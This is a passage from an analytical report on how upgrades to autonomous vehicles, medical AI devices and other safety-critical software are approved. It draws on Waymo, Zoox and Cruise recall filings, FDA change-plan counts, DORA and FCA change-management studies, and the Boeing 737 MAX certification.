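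California's list of seven changes that need approval therefore applies to few of Waymo's upgrades. Waymo doesn't need new approval for a type of road, a higher speed or longer hours if its permit already covers them. The freeway release in the earlier example would have needed the DMV's consent under a narrow permit, but under this one Waymo could start freeway driving once its own Safety Board agreed. The DMV can still withdraw a permission, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

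On 20 August 2025, between the two DMV approvals, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school bus recall to that change. The state had to approve a new make of vehicle twice but did not have to approve this release.

CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* showed no refusals in February 2026. It listed six letters, four from Waymo and two from its former rival Cruise. The commission had approved five, though it later put one of Cruise's approvals on hold, and it approved the sixth letter that August. Six approvals are weak evidence of leniency, because a commission that refused 40% of letters would still approve six in a row about one time in 20. Companies also know the requirements and presumably don't file until they expect to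 meet them.

Even less is public about the DMV's part. The filings give the dates of its approvals but not of Waymo's applications, so they don't show how long the DMV took or whether it first sent an application back.

### How many medical devices have a change plan

A predetermined change control plan lets a medical device maker avoid this kind of wait, but few AI-enabled devices have one. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) counted 43 plans among 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%.

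Other researchers get different numbers. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, of which the FDA cleared 22 in 2025. The 28 plans from 2024 and the 22 radiology plans from 2025 total 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so these counts can't all be right if they use the same definitions.

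A likely cause is inconsistent records. For nine of the 34 devices in the radiology review, the FDA's public database disagreed with the device's summary, and the researchers had to settle each case by hand. The true share of new devices with plans is probably between one in 20 and one in six, and it seems to be rising in radiology.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. But the FDA authorised the first of these plans only in the third quarter of 2023 and didn't publish its final guidance until December 2024. A maker that never intends to retrain its model also doesn't need a plan. The counts leave out plans that the FDA refused or makers withdrew, so they don't show whether low uptake reflects a lack of interest or a strict regulator.

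### What the plans cover

In radiology, most of the planned changes are routine upgrades that involve retraining on new data, making the software work with more equipment, or optimising the algorithm. The public summaries show that a maker may update its model, but they don't describe continuous monitoring of performance or how far performance must fall before the maker retrains.

Hospitals may not hear about an update directly. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 74% of the 43 plans mentioned how the maker would notify users. Of those, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions and 30% on direct correspondence, with some using both. In the published documents, about 28% of the plans lacked at least one of the four elements the FDA recommends, though the makers may have given the FDA more information than was made public.

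A maker can have a plan authorised and never use it. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease without surgery, did use its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly) as the original device. The developers used each patient's data in only one stage of training or testing, so that the model couldn't score well by recognising patients it had already seen. They also compared the new version with the old one within separate groups of patients, a kind of check that would protect children in the insulin pump example.

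None of these counts links plans to faster updates or to fewer recalls. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of recalls among 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had a total of 182 recall events, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls that early are less likely to involve an upgrade, but the summary doesn't separate faults in the original device from faults in an update.

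A proper comparison would need many more devices with plans than exist. If 6% of devices without plans have been recalled, researchers would need roughly 400 devices with plans to reliably detect that plans had halved the rate. They would also have to account for the devices' age, because most devices with plans are new and have had little time to go wrong.

Approval rules can also discourage makers from proposing upgrades. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, the cost and paperwork of a new assessment in the European Union often lead makers to sell an AI model and then leave it unchanged. If the model becomes less accurate as its patients change, the harm is the same as if a regulator had wrongly rejected an upgrade, but there is no record of a refusal. The paper doesn't count such cases. It only partly supports the EU's proposal to adopt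 plans for more devices, because a plan helps only with changes that the maker can predict when applying for assessment.

### Urgent fixes usually come before the paperwork

American recall reports, filed by companies on a form called Part 573, show who decides on urgent fixes. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company's Field Safety Committee took up the case the next day. Waymo began sending out new software on 29 May and had new software and maps on every car by 6 June. It reported the recall to NHTSA on 10 June.

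The same order appears in most of nine recalls by Waymo and Zoox.

| Recall | Fix reached the cars | Report to NHTSA | Timing of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, towed truck | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | 16 February 2024 | 35 days after the fix |
| Waymo, utility pole | 29 May to 6 June 2024 | 10 June 2024 | 4 days after |
| Zoox, hard braking | By 7 November 2024 | 13 March 2025 | 126 days after |
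| Waymo, gates and chains | 7 November to 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 | 137 days after |
| Zoox, prediction error | By 17 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 | 14 days after |
| Waymo, school buses | 5 to 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 23 days after |
| Zoox, crossing lane lines | By 19 December 2025 | 19 December 2025 | Same day |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Driving limits on 20 April 2026, software later | 1 May 2026 | 11 days after the limits |
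| Waymo, freeway construction zones | 16 to 29 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 4 days before the fix began |

In seven of the nine recalls, the company had finished updating its cars by the day it reported, with a median gap of 23 days. Some of the gaps may be slightly too long, because the report on file can be a revised version. For example, NHTSA acknowledged a first notice about flooded roads dated 1 May 2026, but Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is dated 6 May. *Ads software error may cause vehicle to cross center line*, a summary of Zoox's December 2025 recall, gives 29 December as the cut-off for affected software. That is ten days later than the cut-off in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, so the fix may have taken longer than the table suggests.

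NHTSA may already know about a problem when a company files its report late. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) concerns two cars that hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA five days before it started sending out the fix. Zoox spoke to the agency two days after one of its test vehicles braked too hard and a motorcycle ran into the back of it.

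NHTSA was already investigating in both of the cases with gaps of more than 100 days. It opened an inquiry into Zoox's braking on 10 May 2024 and closed it with the recall, according to NHTSA's *PE24015 Close Resume*. It opened an inquiry into Waymo's collisions with gates and chains three days after opening the Zoox one. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes long discussions with the agency about how to compare the risks of automated vehicles. Waymo was able to put the new software on every car more than four months before its Safety Board agreed to a recall. The company and the agency apparently spent that time discussing whether the old software had a reportable defect.

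This arrangement saves time when the fix is good. Waymo updated the last car 16 days after the utility pole crash. If it had also needed an outside approval that took 42 days, the commission's fastest time, the fix would have taken about two months. But no outsider checked the new software before Waymo installed it across the fleet.

### Restrict first, then repair

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on construction zones, shows how the company divides these decisions internally. In April 2026, several cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had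 found the causes.

The Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later. NHTSA received its first notice on 12 June. By then the restrictions had been in place for more than three weeks, having begun well before either the board or the regulator acted.

Having one body that can stop the cars quickly and a slower one that judges the evidence fits the earlier argument that pausing should take fewer signatures than approving. But the events of May show that lifting a restriction is an upgrade like any other. The April measures were meant to make freeway driving safe near closures, and a month later they failed to keep seven cars out of closed lanes.

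The June software didn't resolve the problem either, and in November 2026 Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, along with one for cars that failed to obey people directing traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo had already deployed a fix for the traffic direction fault but was still developing one for the closed lanes. NHTSA is also examining whether the school bus fix worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A deployment date shows when a company admitted a fix, which may be long before anyone knows whether the fix works.

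### What recalls leave out

Most of these recalls should not be counted as wrongly admitted upgrades. In five of Waymo's six recalls in the table, the affected software goes back to March 2022, so the faults had probably been there for a long time, and the upgrade fixed them. Only the school bus report attributes the fault to a particular new release. In the other five cases, an approver who refused upgrades as a precaution would have kept the dangerous version running.

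A wrongly admitted upgrade can do more harm as the fleet grows. The towed truck recall in early 2024 covered 444 vehicles. For the November 2026 recalls, The Machine Record gives a figure of 3,871, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488. A faulty release that reaches every car now affects roughly nine or ten times as many vehicles as it did in early 2024, which makes a staged rollout more valuable.

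Recall reports also omit the number of releases that caused no trouble. Regulators would need very different approval rules if one release in 20 were bad than if one in 200 were, but either rate could produce the same single recall. In China, researchers who could match the industry ministry's filings of over-the-air updates with the market regulator's recall plans should be able to work out what share of filed updates later needed a recall. To learn how many beneficial updates never reached the cars, they would also need the filings that the ministry rejected and those that carmakers withdrew.

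## What surveys and interviews say about approval in practice

Recall reports leave out trouble-free releases, but surveys can cover them, since researchers can ask people how often their releases fail and who has to approve them. The best-known surveys come from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that became part of Google Cloud in 2018. Few of its respondents build machines, but people who argue that approval boards don't work usually cite its findings.

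### DORA's case against approval boards

DORA rates software teams on how often they release, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of their changes fail. Forsgren, Humble and Kim found in *Accelerate* (2018) that teams needing approval from an outside manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes) released less often, took longer to get finished changes to users and recovered more slowly. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. Forsgren and her co-authors concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process.

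DORA examined the question again in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), with almost 1,000 respondents. It combined their answers, given on graded scales, into two scores. One measured how far a team depended on a board or senior manager to approve significant changes, and the other measured whether people had a clear, lightweight process. Respondents who depended on such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group, while those with a clear process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the highest.

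DORA recommends that a colleague on the developer's team review each change, with automated tests and limits that the colleague can't override, such as a cap on running costs.

The 2.6 figure can make the difference seem larger than it is, because only 12% of respondents, or about 120 people, were low performers. If half of all respondents had a heavy process, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with 7% of the other half, so most respondents with a heavy process would still be above the lowest group. DORA tested the links between practices and results using partial least squares, a method based on correlations. The link between approvals and performance met only the 5% significance threshold, while most of the others met the 0.1% threshold.

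### Why the surveys say little about safety

Two of DORA's four measures are about speed, so a team that waits three weeks for a board to meet will score badly on them even if the board catches every dangerous fault. The share of changes that fail matters more for safety, and DORA found no evidence that formal approval lowers it.

But the survey measured failures coarsely. Respondents chose from six bands, the lowest being 0% to 15%, so a team could cut its failures from 14% of changes to 1% and still give the same answer. The 2019 report also describes DORA's earlier research in two conflicting ways. One sentence, read literally, links heavy approval to fewer failures, while another reports no evidence of such a link. The second matches *Accelerate*, so the first is probably a mistake.

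DORA also found support for the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches of changes less often, and that these batches fail more often. Part of this effect could come from counting failures per release. Suppose a team makes one change a month, and each change has an independent 5% chance of being faulty.

| | Monthly releases | Quarterly releases |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in each release | 1 | 3 |
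| Releases per year | 12 | 4 |
| Chance that a release contains a fault | 5% | 14% |
| Faulty releases per year, on average | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The quarterly team's failure rate is almost three times as high, although it makes the same number of faulty changes. Bundling still makes failures harder to trace, because engineers have three changes to search instead of one. Changes that work separately also may not work together.

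The biggest problem is that failures may lead organisations to create boards. DORA's own guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, says organisations often add approvals when their systems have become unstable, and argues that this makes things worse by creating larger batches of changes. That may be true, but a survey that questions each team only once can't separate any harm a board does from the problems that led managers to create it.

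Sending every change to a board may have different effects from having a board at all. Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes research by one of the firm's analysts, who found that referring all changes to a board did not correlate with failure rates or system availability. Effective change management as a whole, however, correlated strongly with better availability. This fits the earlier conclusion that one rule for all upgrades is probably a mistake.

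### Boards that refuse almost nothing

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, compared what firms said about their approvals with their records. Its report, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), covers 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms that together made more than a million software and equipment changes in 2019. The firms supplied figures on changes and incidents and answered questions about their procedures, and their board members filled in a confidential questionnaire.

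Firms' own assessments were a poor guide to how well they managed changes. In an earlier questionnaire, most firms had described their change management as mature, but changes were consistently one of the top causes of disruption in the incidents they reported. Most board members who answered the new questionnaire were also confident that their firms could make changes without incident. DORA's respondents may be just as optimistic about their own teams.

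Change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected nothing all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards provide much assurance. It suggested that many work more like flight control, which would mean scheduling changes so that they don't conflict.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, though. About 3.8% of the major changes that went ahead caused an incident. Suppose a board approves 90 of 100 changes, and the approved changes cause incidents at that rate. The board stopped about three quarters of the bad changes if all ten it refused would have caused incidents, but none if all ten were sound.

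The figure does show that board members don't behave like the independent approvers in Sah and Stiglitz's theory. If ten members judged independently and any one could veto a change, each would have to pass about 99% of proposals for the board to approve 90%. In the earlier example, each approver passed only 90% of the beneficial upgrades and far fewer of the harmful ones. Staff may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting, as developers do with release candidates that fail internal tests. Members may also agree because everyone else seems satisfied.

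Overall, 1.6% of changes caused incidents. The rate for major changes was more than twice as high, even though they generally received more scrutiny. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller ones, so the figures don't show that scrutiny caused the incidents. DORA's comparison has the same problem, because organisations with complicated systems may have both more boards and more failures.

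The FCA's other results partly support DORA. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases did better on a combined measure of the number, severity and length of incidents their changes caused, and whether customers noticed them. But firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for longer also did better, which suggests that formal oversight can work once people are used to it.

Firms can also avoid full review through an emergency route that shortens some checks. Emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of changes overall but almost 20% at some firms. The FCA linked high numbers to old technology that often needs urgent repair, so they aren't evidence of cheating, though a quicker route does give staff a reason to call a change urgent. About 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly less than the overall rate. That doesn't show that full checks are worthless, because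 staff may have recorded some new problems under the incident they were already fixing.

### More code, same reviewers

AI adds to the pressure on approvers because it lets developers produce more changes. From its 2024 survey of nearly 3,000 people, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in a respondent's use of AI was associated with 1.3% faster approvals and, in the respondent's judgement, 3.4% better code. It was also associated with a 7.2% drop in the stability of releases and a 1.5% drop in the rate at which teams delivered changes.

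Respondents thought the code was better and approvals were quicker, but more releases went wrong. DORA suspected that developers were using AI to write larger changes. It also warned that faster approvals aren't necessarily more thorough, since reviewers may trust AI too much.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 respondents, found that greater use of AI was now associated with delivering more changes, but still with more unstable releases. DORA also tested the argument that instability matters less if AI helps teams repair faults quickly, and found no evidence that AI made instability any less harmful to products or to the people working on them.

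These results mostly describe people who used AI as an assistant. In 2025, 61% of respondents had never used an AI agent that could change code without direct oversight. More recently, *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a report by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, in which teams describe pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability.

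A bottleneck is likely because reviewers have limited time. A reviewer with 40 hours a week can spend two hours on each of 20 changes. If AI raises the number to 60, the reviewer can either spend 40 minutes on each, which makes it easier for harmful changes to get through, or let 40 more changes join the queue every week, which delays good ones. A robot developer would face the same choice, but some of its tests need a real robot and a real corridor, and AI can't speed those up nearly as much.

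### What engineers of safety-critical systems describe

DORA's advice suits software that a team can repair quickly. Its best teams in 2019 restored service in less than an hour, so a bad release might cost an online shop an hour of sales, while a bad release on a hospital robot might break a patient's hip. DORA's failure rate would count both equally, because it includes any change that degrades service and needs a repair. Only about 3% of the 2019 respondents, or roughly 30 people, worked in industry and manufacturing, so even a large difference between machines and websites would have been hard to detect.

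*Towards Continuous Integration and Continuous Delivery in the Automotive Industry* (2016), an analysis by engineers rather than a survey, explains that new software for a car can come from many sources, each of which has already put its part through its own release process. A safety analyst then identifies situations that could be hazardous and tests the release candidate in them before anyone installs it in a car.

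This is approval in series, but the approvers examine different things. A supplier can confirm that its brake software works, but only someone with the whole car can test whether the brakes respond in time for a new driving model. The theory's warning about approvers who read the same report therefore applies less strongly here, but its warning about delay applies more strongly because the release has to wait for the slowest supplier. If ten suppliers each have an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, all ten will be ready only 35% of the time.

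*Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (2021), also an engineering proposal, likewise argues that frequent releases of safety-critical software require checks on the whole system and people from several engineering disciplines. To reduce the delay, it proposes automating part of the safety assessment. Engineers would maintain a model of how a fault in each component could lead to an accident, and software would use it to reassess safety when a component changed. The people who approve the release would then have more time for hazards that the model leaves out.

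Approvers are only one cause of delay. *The Automotive Take on Continuous Experimentation* (2020), a study of several cases in the car industry, examined why carmakers seldom test new software on vehicles in use, as web companies do with their sites. People in the industry saw the practice as beneficial but said it was hindered by a conservative organisational and legal framework, as the theory of approval in series would predict, and by significant technical problems, such as cars' limited computing resources. Removing an approval step wouldn't give a car enough spare computing power to run a new driving model in shadow mode beside the old one.

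Approvers may also not know what evidence to ask for when a system has learned components. Heyn et al. (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people about safety-critical machine learning. The interviewees included developers of perception and automated driving systems, a data scientist, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager. A runtime monitor is software that checks a learned model while it runs and can intervene if something goes wrong.

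The difficulties that Heyn et al. studied matter for approval because an approver needs a specification to check a release against. For the hospital robot, someone has to decide how many recorded encounters with people on crutches the training data should contain, and what the monitor should do if the robot meets someone in a wheelchair for the first time. If nobody has decided these things, a second or third signature adds little. Sah and Stiglitz's theory assumes that approvers have some way to tell good proposals from bad ones.

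Ten interviews can show what kinds of problems engineers face, but not how common those problems are. Even if Heyn and colleagues had chosen the ten engineers at random, there would be a 6% chance that none of them had a problem that affects a quarter of such engineers.

### Upgrades the operator never hears about

The theory also assumes that every approver sees the proposal. The FCA found that most of the 23 firms it studied didn't track changes made by outside suppliers, although outside teams did more than 30% of the firms' development work. Firms complained that suppliers often don't tell customers about changes. Suppliers caused 18% of the incidents that financial firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and 22% of those came from a change the supplier had made. Supplier changes therefore caused about 4% of all reported incidents, or roughly 40 that year.

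Hospitals are in a similar position when a vendor updates its robots or diagnostic software, and may well be in a weaker one, since many have fewer software engineers than a large bank. People at the FCA's workshops suggested using contracts to reduce the risk. A hospital's contract could require the vendor to announce each upgrade, describe what it changes and give the hospital time to test it locally.

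The FCA's results also suggest asking hospitals how many vendor updates to their AI tools they received last year, how many their staff knew about beforehand, how many they tested locally before use, and how many they delayed or refused. These questions would be more useful than asking whether a committee governs the tools, because a hospital can truthfully say yes even if the committee has never refused an upgrade.

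## What case reports show about approvals that failed or were contested

After a serious failure, investigators can read the emails and question the people who signed off to work out what each of them knew, which a survey can't do. Federal agencies have published part of the record on incidents involving Waymo's cars and school buses. A law firm examined how Cruise behaved after a crash in San Francisco, and an international panel and a congressional committee examined Boeing's 737 MAX. The main accounts of Aurora's trucks and of a faulty update to ChatGPT come from the companies themselves, so they deserve more suspicion.

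### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that has its stop signals on. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall filing, this feature caused no trouble at school buses until the August 2025 release with the new prediction method. After that release, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove past the extended stop arm. A reviewer who tested only the new prediction method could easily have missed the fault, because it arose from how the method worked with the older feature.

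Waymo alone had authority over the release and the fix. The first known incident happened on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November.

All 519 of the Austin school district's buses carry cameras that record illegal passes, so the district had unusually good evidence of its own. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the school year began in August. Five came after Waymo assured the district in writing on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was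 still in the road.

The district demanded that Waymo stop its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, and the district couldn't force it to comply because Texas has barred local authorities from regulating self-driving vehicles since 2017. The district could send tickets, but one of its officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

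Those five violations don't prove that the fix failed, because the cars may still have been running the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the new version. But Waymo sent its assurance on the day the rollout began, when most of the fleet can't have had the fix. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* reports another violation on 1 December, when every car had the new software. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January.

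The district recorded too few violations to show whether the fix helped. Before the fix, the cameras recorded about 1.5 violations a week. The five new ones came in roughly five school weeks, allowing for holidays, and the old rate would have produced seven or eight in that time. Even if the fix had no effect, there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time. The fix also addressed only one cause. Waymo linked 12 tickets to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations apparently had another cause.

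In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. The district's transport director said two or three more violations occurred after the test.

One of the January violations involved a human error that a software fix could miss. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The investigators haven't yet determined the probable cause, but the car had stopped and the worker's wrong answer sent it on. Waymo's recall remedy changed only the driving software. If the car had been allowed to move only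 when the software and the worker both judged the bus's signals to be off, one wrong answer wouldn't have been enough, though cars would sometimes have waited unnecessarily.

Waymo had a safety argument for refusing to pause. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If a pause had led Waymo's passengers to switch to human drivers for eight hours a day, pedestrians might have been less safe overall. The school bus fault had also not caused any collisions.

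Waymo's record around school buses looks much worse. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or nearly 200 per school week. Waymo's 1.5 illegal passes a week would match the human rate only if its cars made up about one in 130 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. Waymo could also have tried a narrower restriction than the district demanded, such as avoiding streets with bus stops at school hours. It similarly restricted freeway driving in 2026 while it worked on the construction zone fault.

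Federal officials asked questions but did not order a pause. On 24 November 2025, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at school hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses. The next day, NHTSA demanded details of every related software change since March 2020, any planned for the next 120 days, and the company's procedures for grounding its fleet (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Failing to answer could have cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day.

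On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began a formal review of whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, most incidents could have come later even if the fix lowered the weekly rate. The agency is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

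### Cruise after the San Francisco crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent, whose analysis appears in Quinn Emanuel's *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024), found that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, which triggered its programmed response of pulling out of traffic. A camera on the left of the car captured the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software didn't classify or track her. The car finally stopped because it detected a problem with a wheel, not because it detected the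 woman underneath.

Cruise had chosen this response itself. California's DMV and Public Utilities Commission had permitted the service, but the permit rules left such software details to the company. Pulling over is usually sensible, and San Francisco officials had complained for months about driverless cars stalling in traffic. In this crash, as with the school buses in Austin, a function meant to keep the car from blocking others moved it when it should have stayed still.

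Road testing was unlikely to expose the fault. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that the response could cause a serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. Even at the higher rate, a fleet would have about a 60% chance of driving that far without such an injury. To catch the fault before release, an approver would have had to ask what the car would do if it had not detected that a person was underneath it.

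Regulators then had to decide whether the cars should keep running, and they depended on Cruise for the facts. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise met officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives planned to show a video of the whole event without explaining it. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise made sure the officials understood what had happened after the first stop. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

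The DMV said it learned about the second movement from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states two days later. Until then, most of its driverless fleet had kept operating with software that could respond the same way to a similar crash.

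Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that employees had set out to deceive officials. Whatever the reason for the omission, DMV officials could not consider the dragging in their decision if they hadn't heard about it. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

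Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so they would stay still after a crash like this one. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other senior people. It also paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to closer reporting. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the corrected software never ran for long in driverless service.

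### PACCAR and the observer in Aurora's trucks

Aurora announced on 1 May 2025 that its trucks had begun carrying commercial loads between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Its Safety Review Board had approved the launch, and Texas did not then require a state permit for it. About two weeks later, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote on the company's blog that PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked for a person in the driver's seat because of "certain prototype parts" in the base vehicle.

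Urmson disagreed that this was necessary. He wrote that Aurora's safety case rested on tests covering nearly 10,000 requirements, and that the company was confident the truck could drive safely without anyone in the seat. Aurora nevertheless moved an observer, who had been riding in the back on some trips, to the front. The observer would not drive, and the software would still bring the truck to a stop in an emergency.

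PACCAR had no seat on Aurora's board and no public authority over the launch. Aurora's post described a request from PACCAR and didn't mention any contractual right to insist on it. But Aurora needs trucks, and few companies can build heavy ones with the backup steering and braking that driverless operation requires, so PACCAR had little need for a formal veto.

PACCAR may well have been right to object, because, like the maker of the hospital robot's brakes, it could have known about a weakness that the software developer's tests missed. It could also have been protecting itself. If a truck with its badge killed someone, PACCAR's reputation would suffer, while Aurora would get most of the immediate benefit from launching early. Aurora didn't name the parts or explain how a person who wasn't driving would reduce the risk from them, so outsiders can't tell whether the upgrade should have been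 approved over PACCAR's objection.

The timing was odd in either case, because the two companies had worked together for years and PACCAR presumably knew about its own prototype parts before the launch. Asking PACCAR to sign the release beforehand would have revealed the disagreement while the trucks still had drivers. It might also have led to a more precise condition, such as replacing a particular part after a certain mileage.

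Aurora kept using observers and drove more than 100,000 miles with them in 2025. Later that year it announced plans to run trucks from another maker, International, without an observer in 2026. A company can avoid a partner's veto by changing suppliers, though this takes much longer than persuading the first partner.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and an outdated description

The Boeing 737 MAX came before modern AI, but it is probably the best-documented example of approvers judging an earlier version of an automatic function. When a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the plane's nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

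Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only if g-forces were also strong, and could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. One faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected the tilt.

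The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authority to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, but it delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), a review by the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, found that Boeing hadn't updated the certification documents to reflect changes to MCAS, part of the plane's flight control system. It also found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other, so the agency couldn't independently judge whether Boeing's plans for checking MCAS were adequate.

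The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the more powerful version, but key certification engineers and the people who decided what training pilots needed did not. A form that recorded only whether "the FAA" had received the information might still have been marked "yes".

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) also describes warnings inside Boeing. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2015, an engineer asked whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor would leave the plane vulnerable, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

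Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX's pilots needed simulator training. On 30 March 2016, the day Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The chief technical pilot's later messages suggest that the pilot, too, didn't know about the expansion until months afterwards. If so, both the pilot and the FAA officials were relying on the old description of MCAS. A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022.

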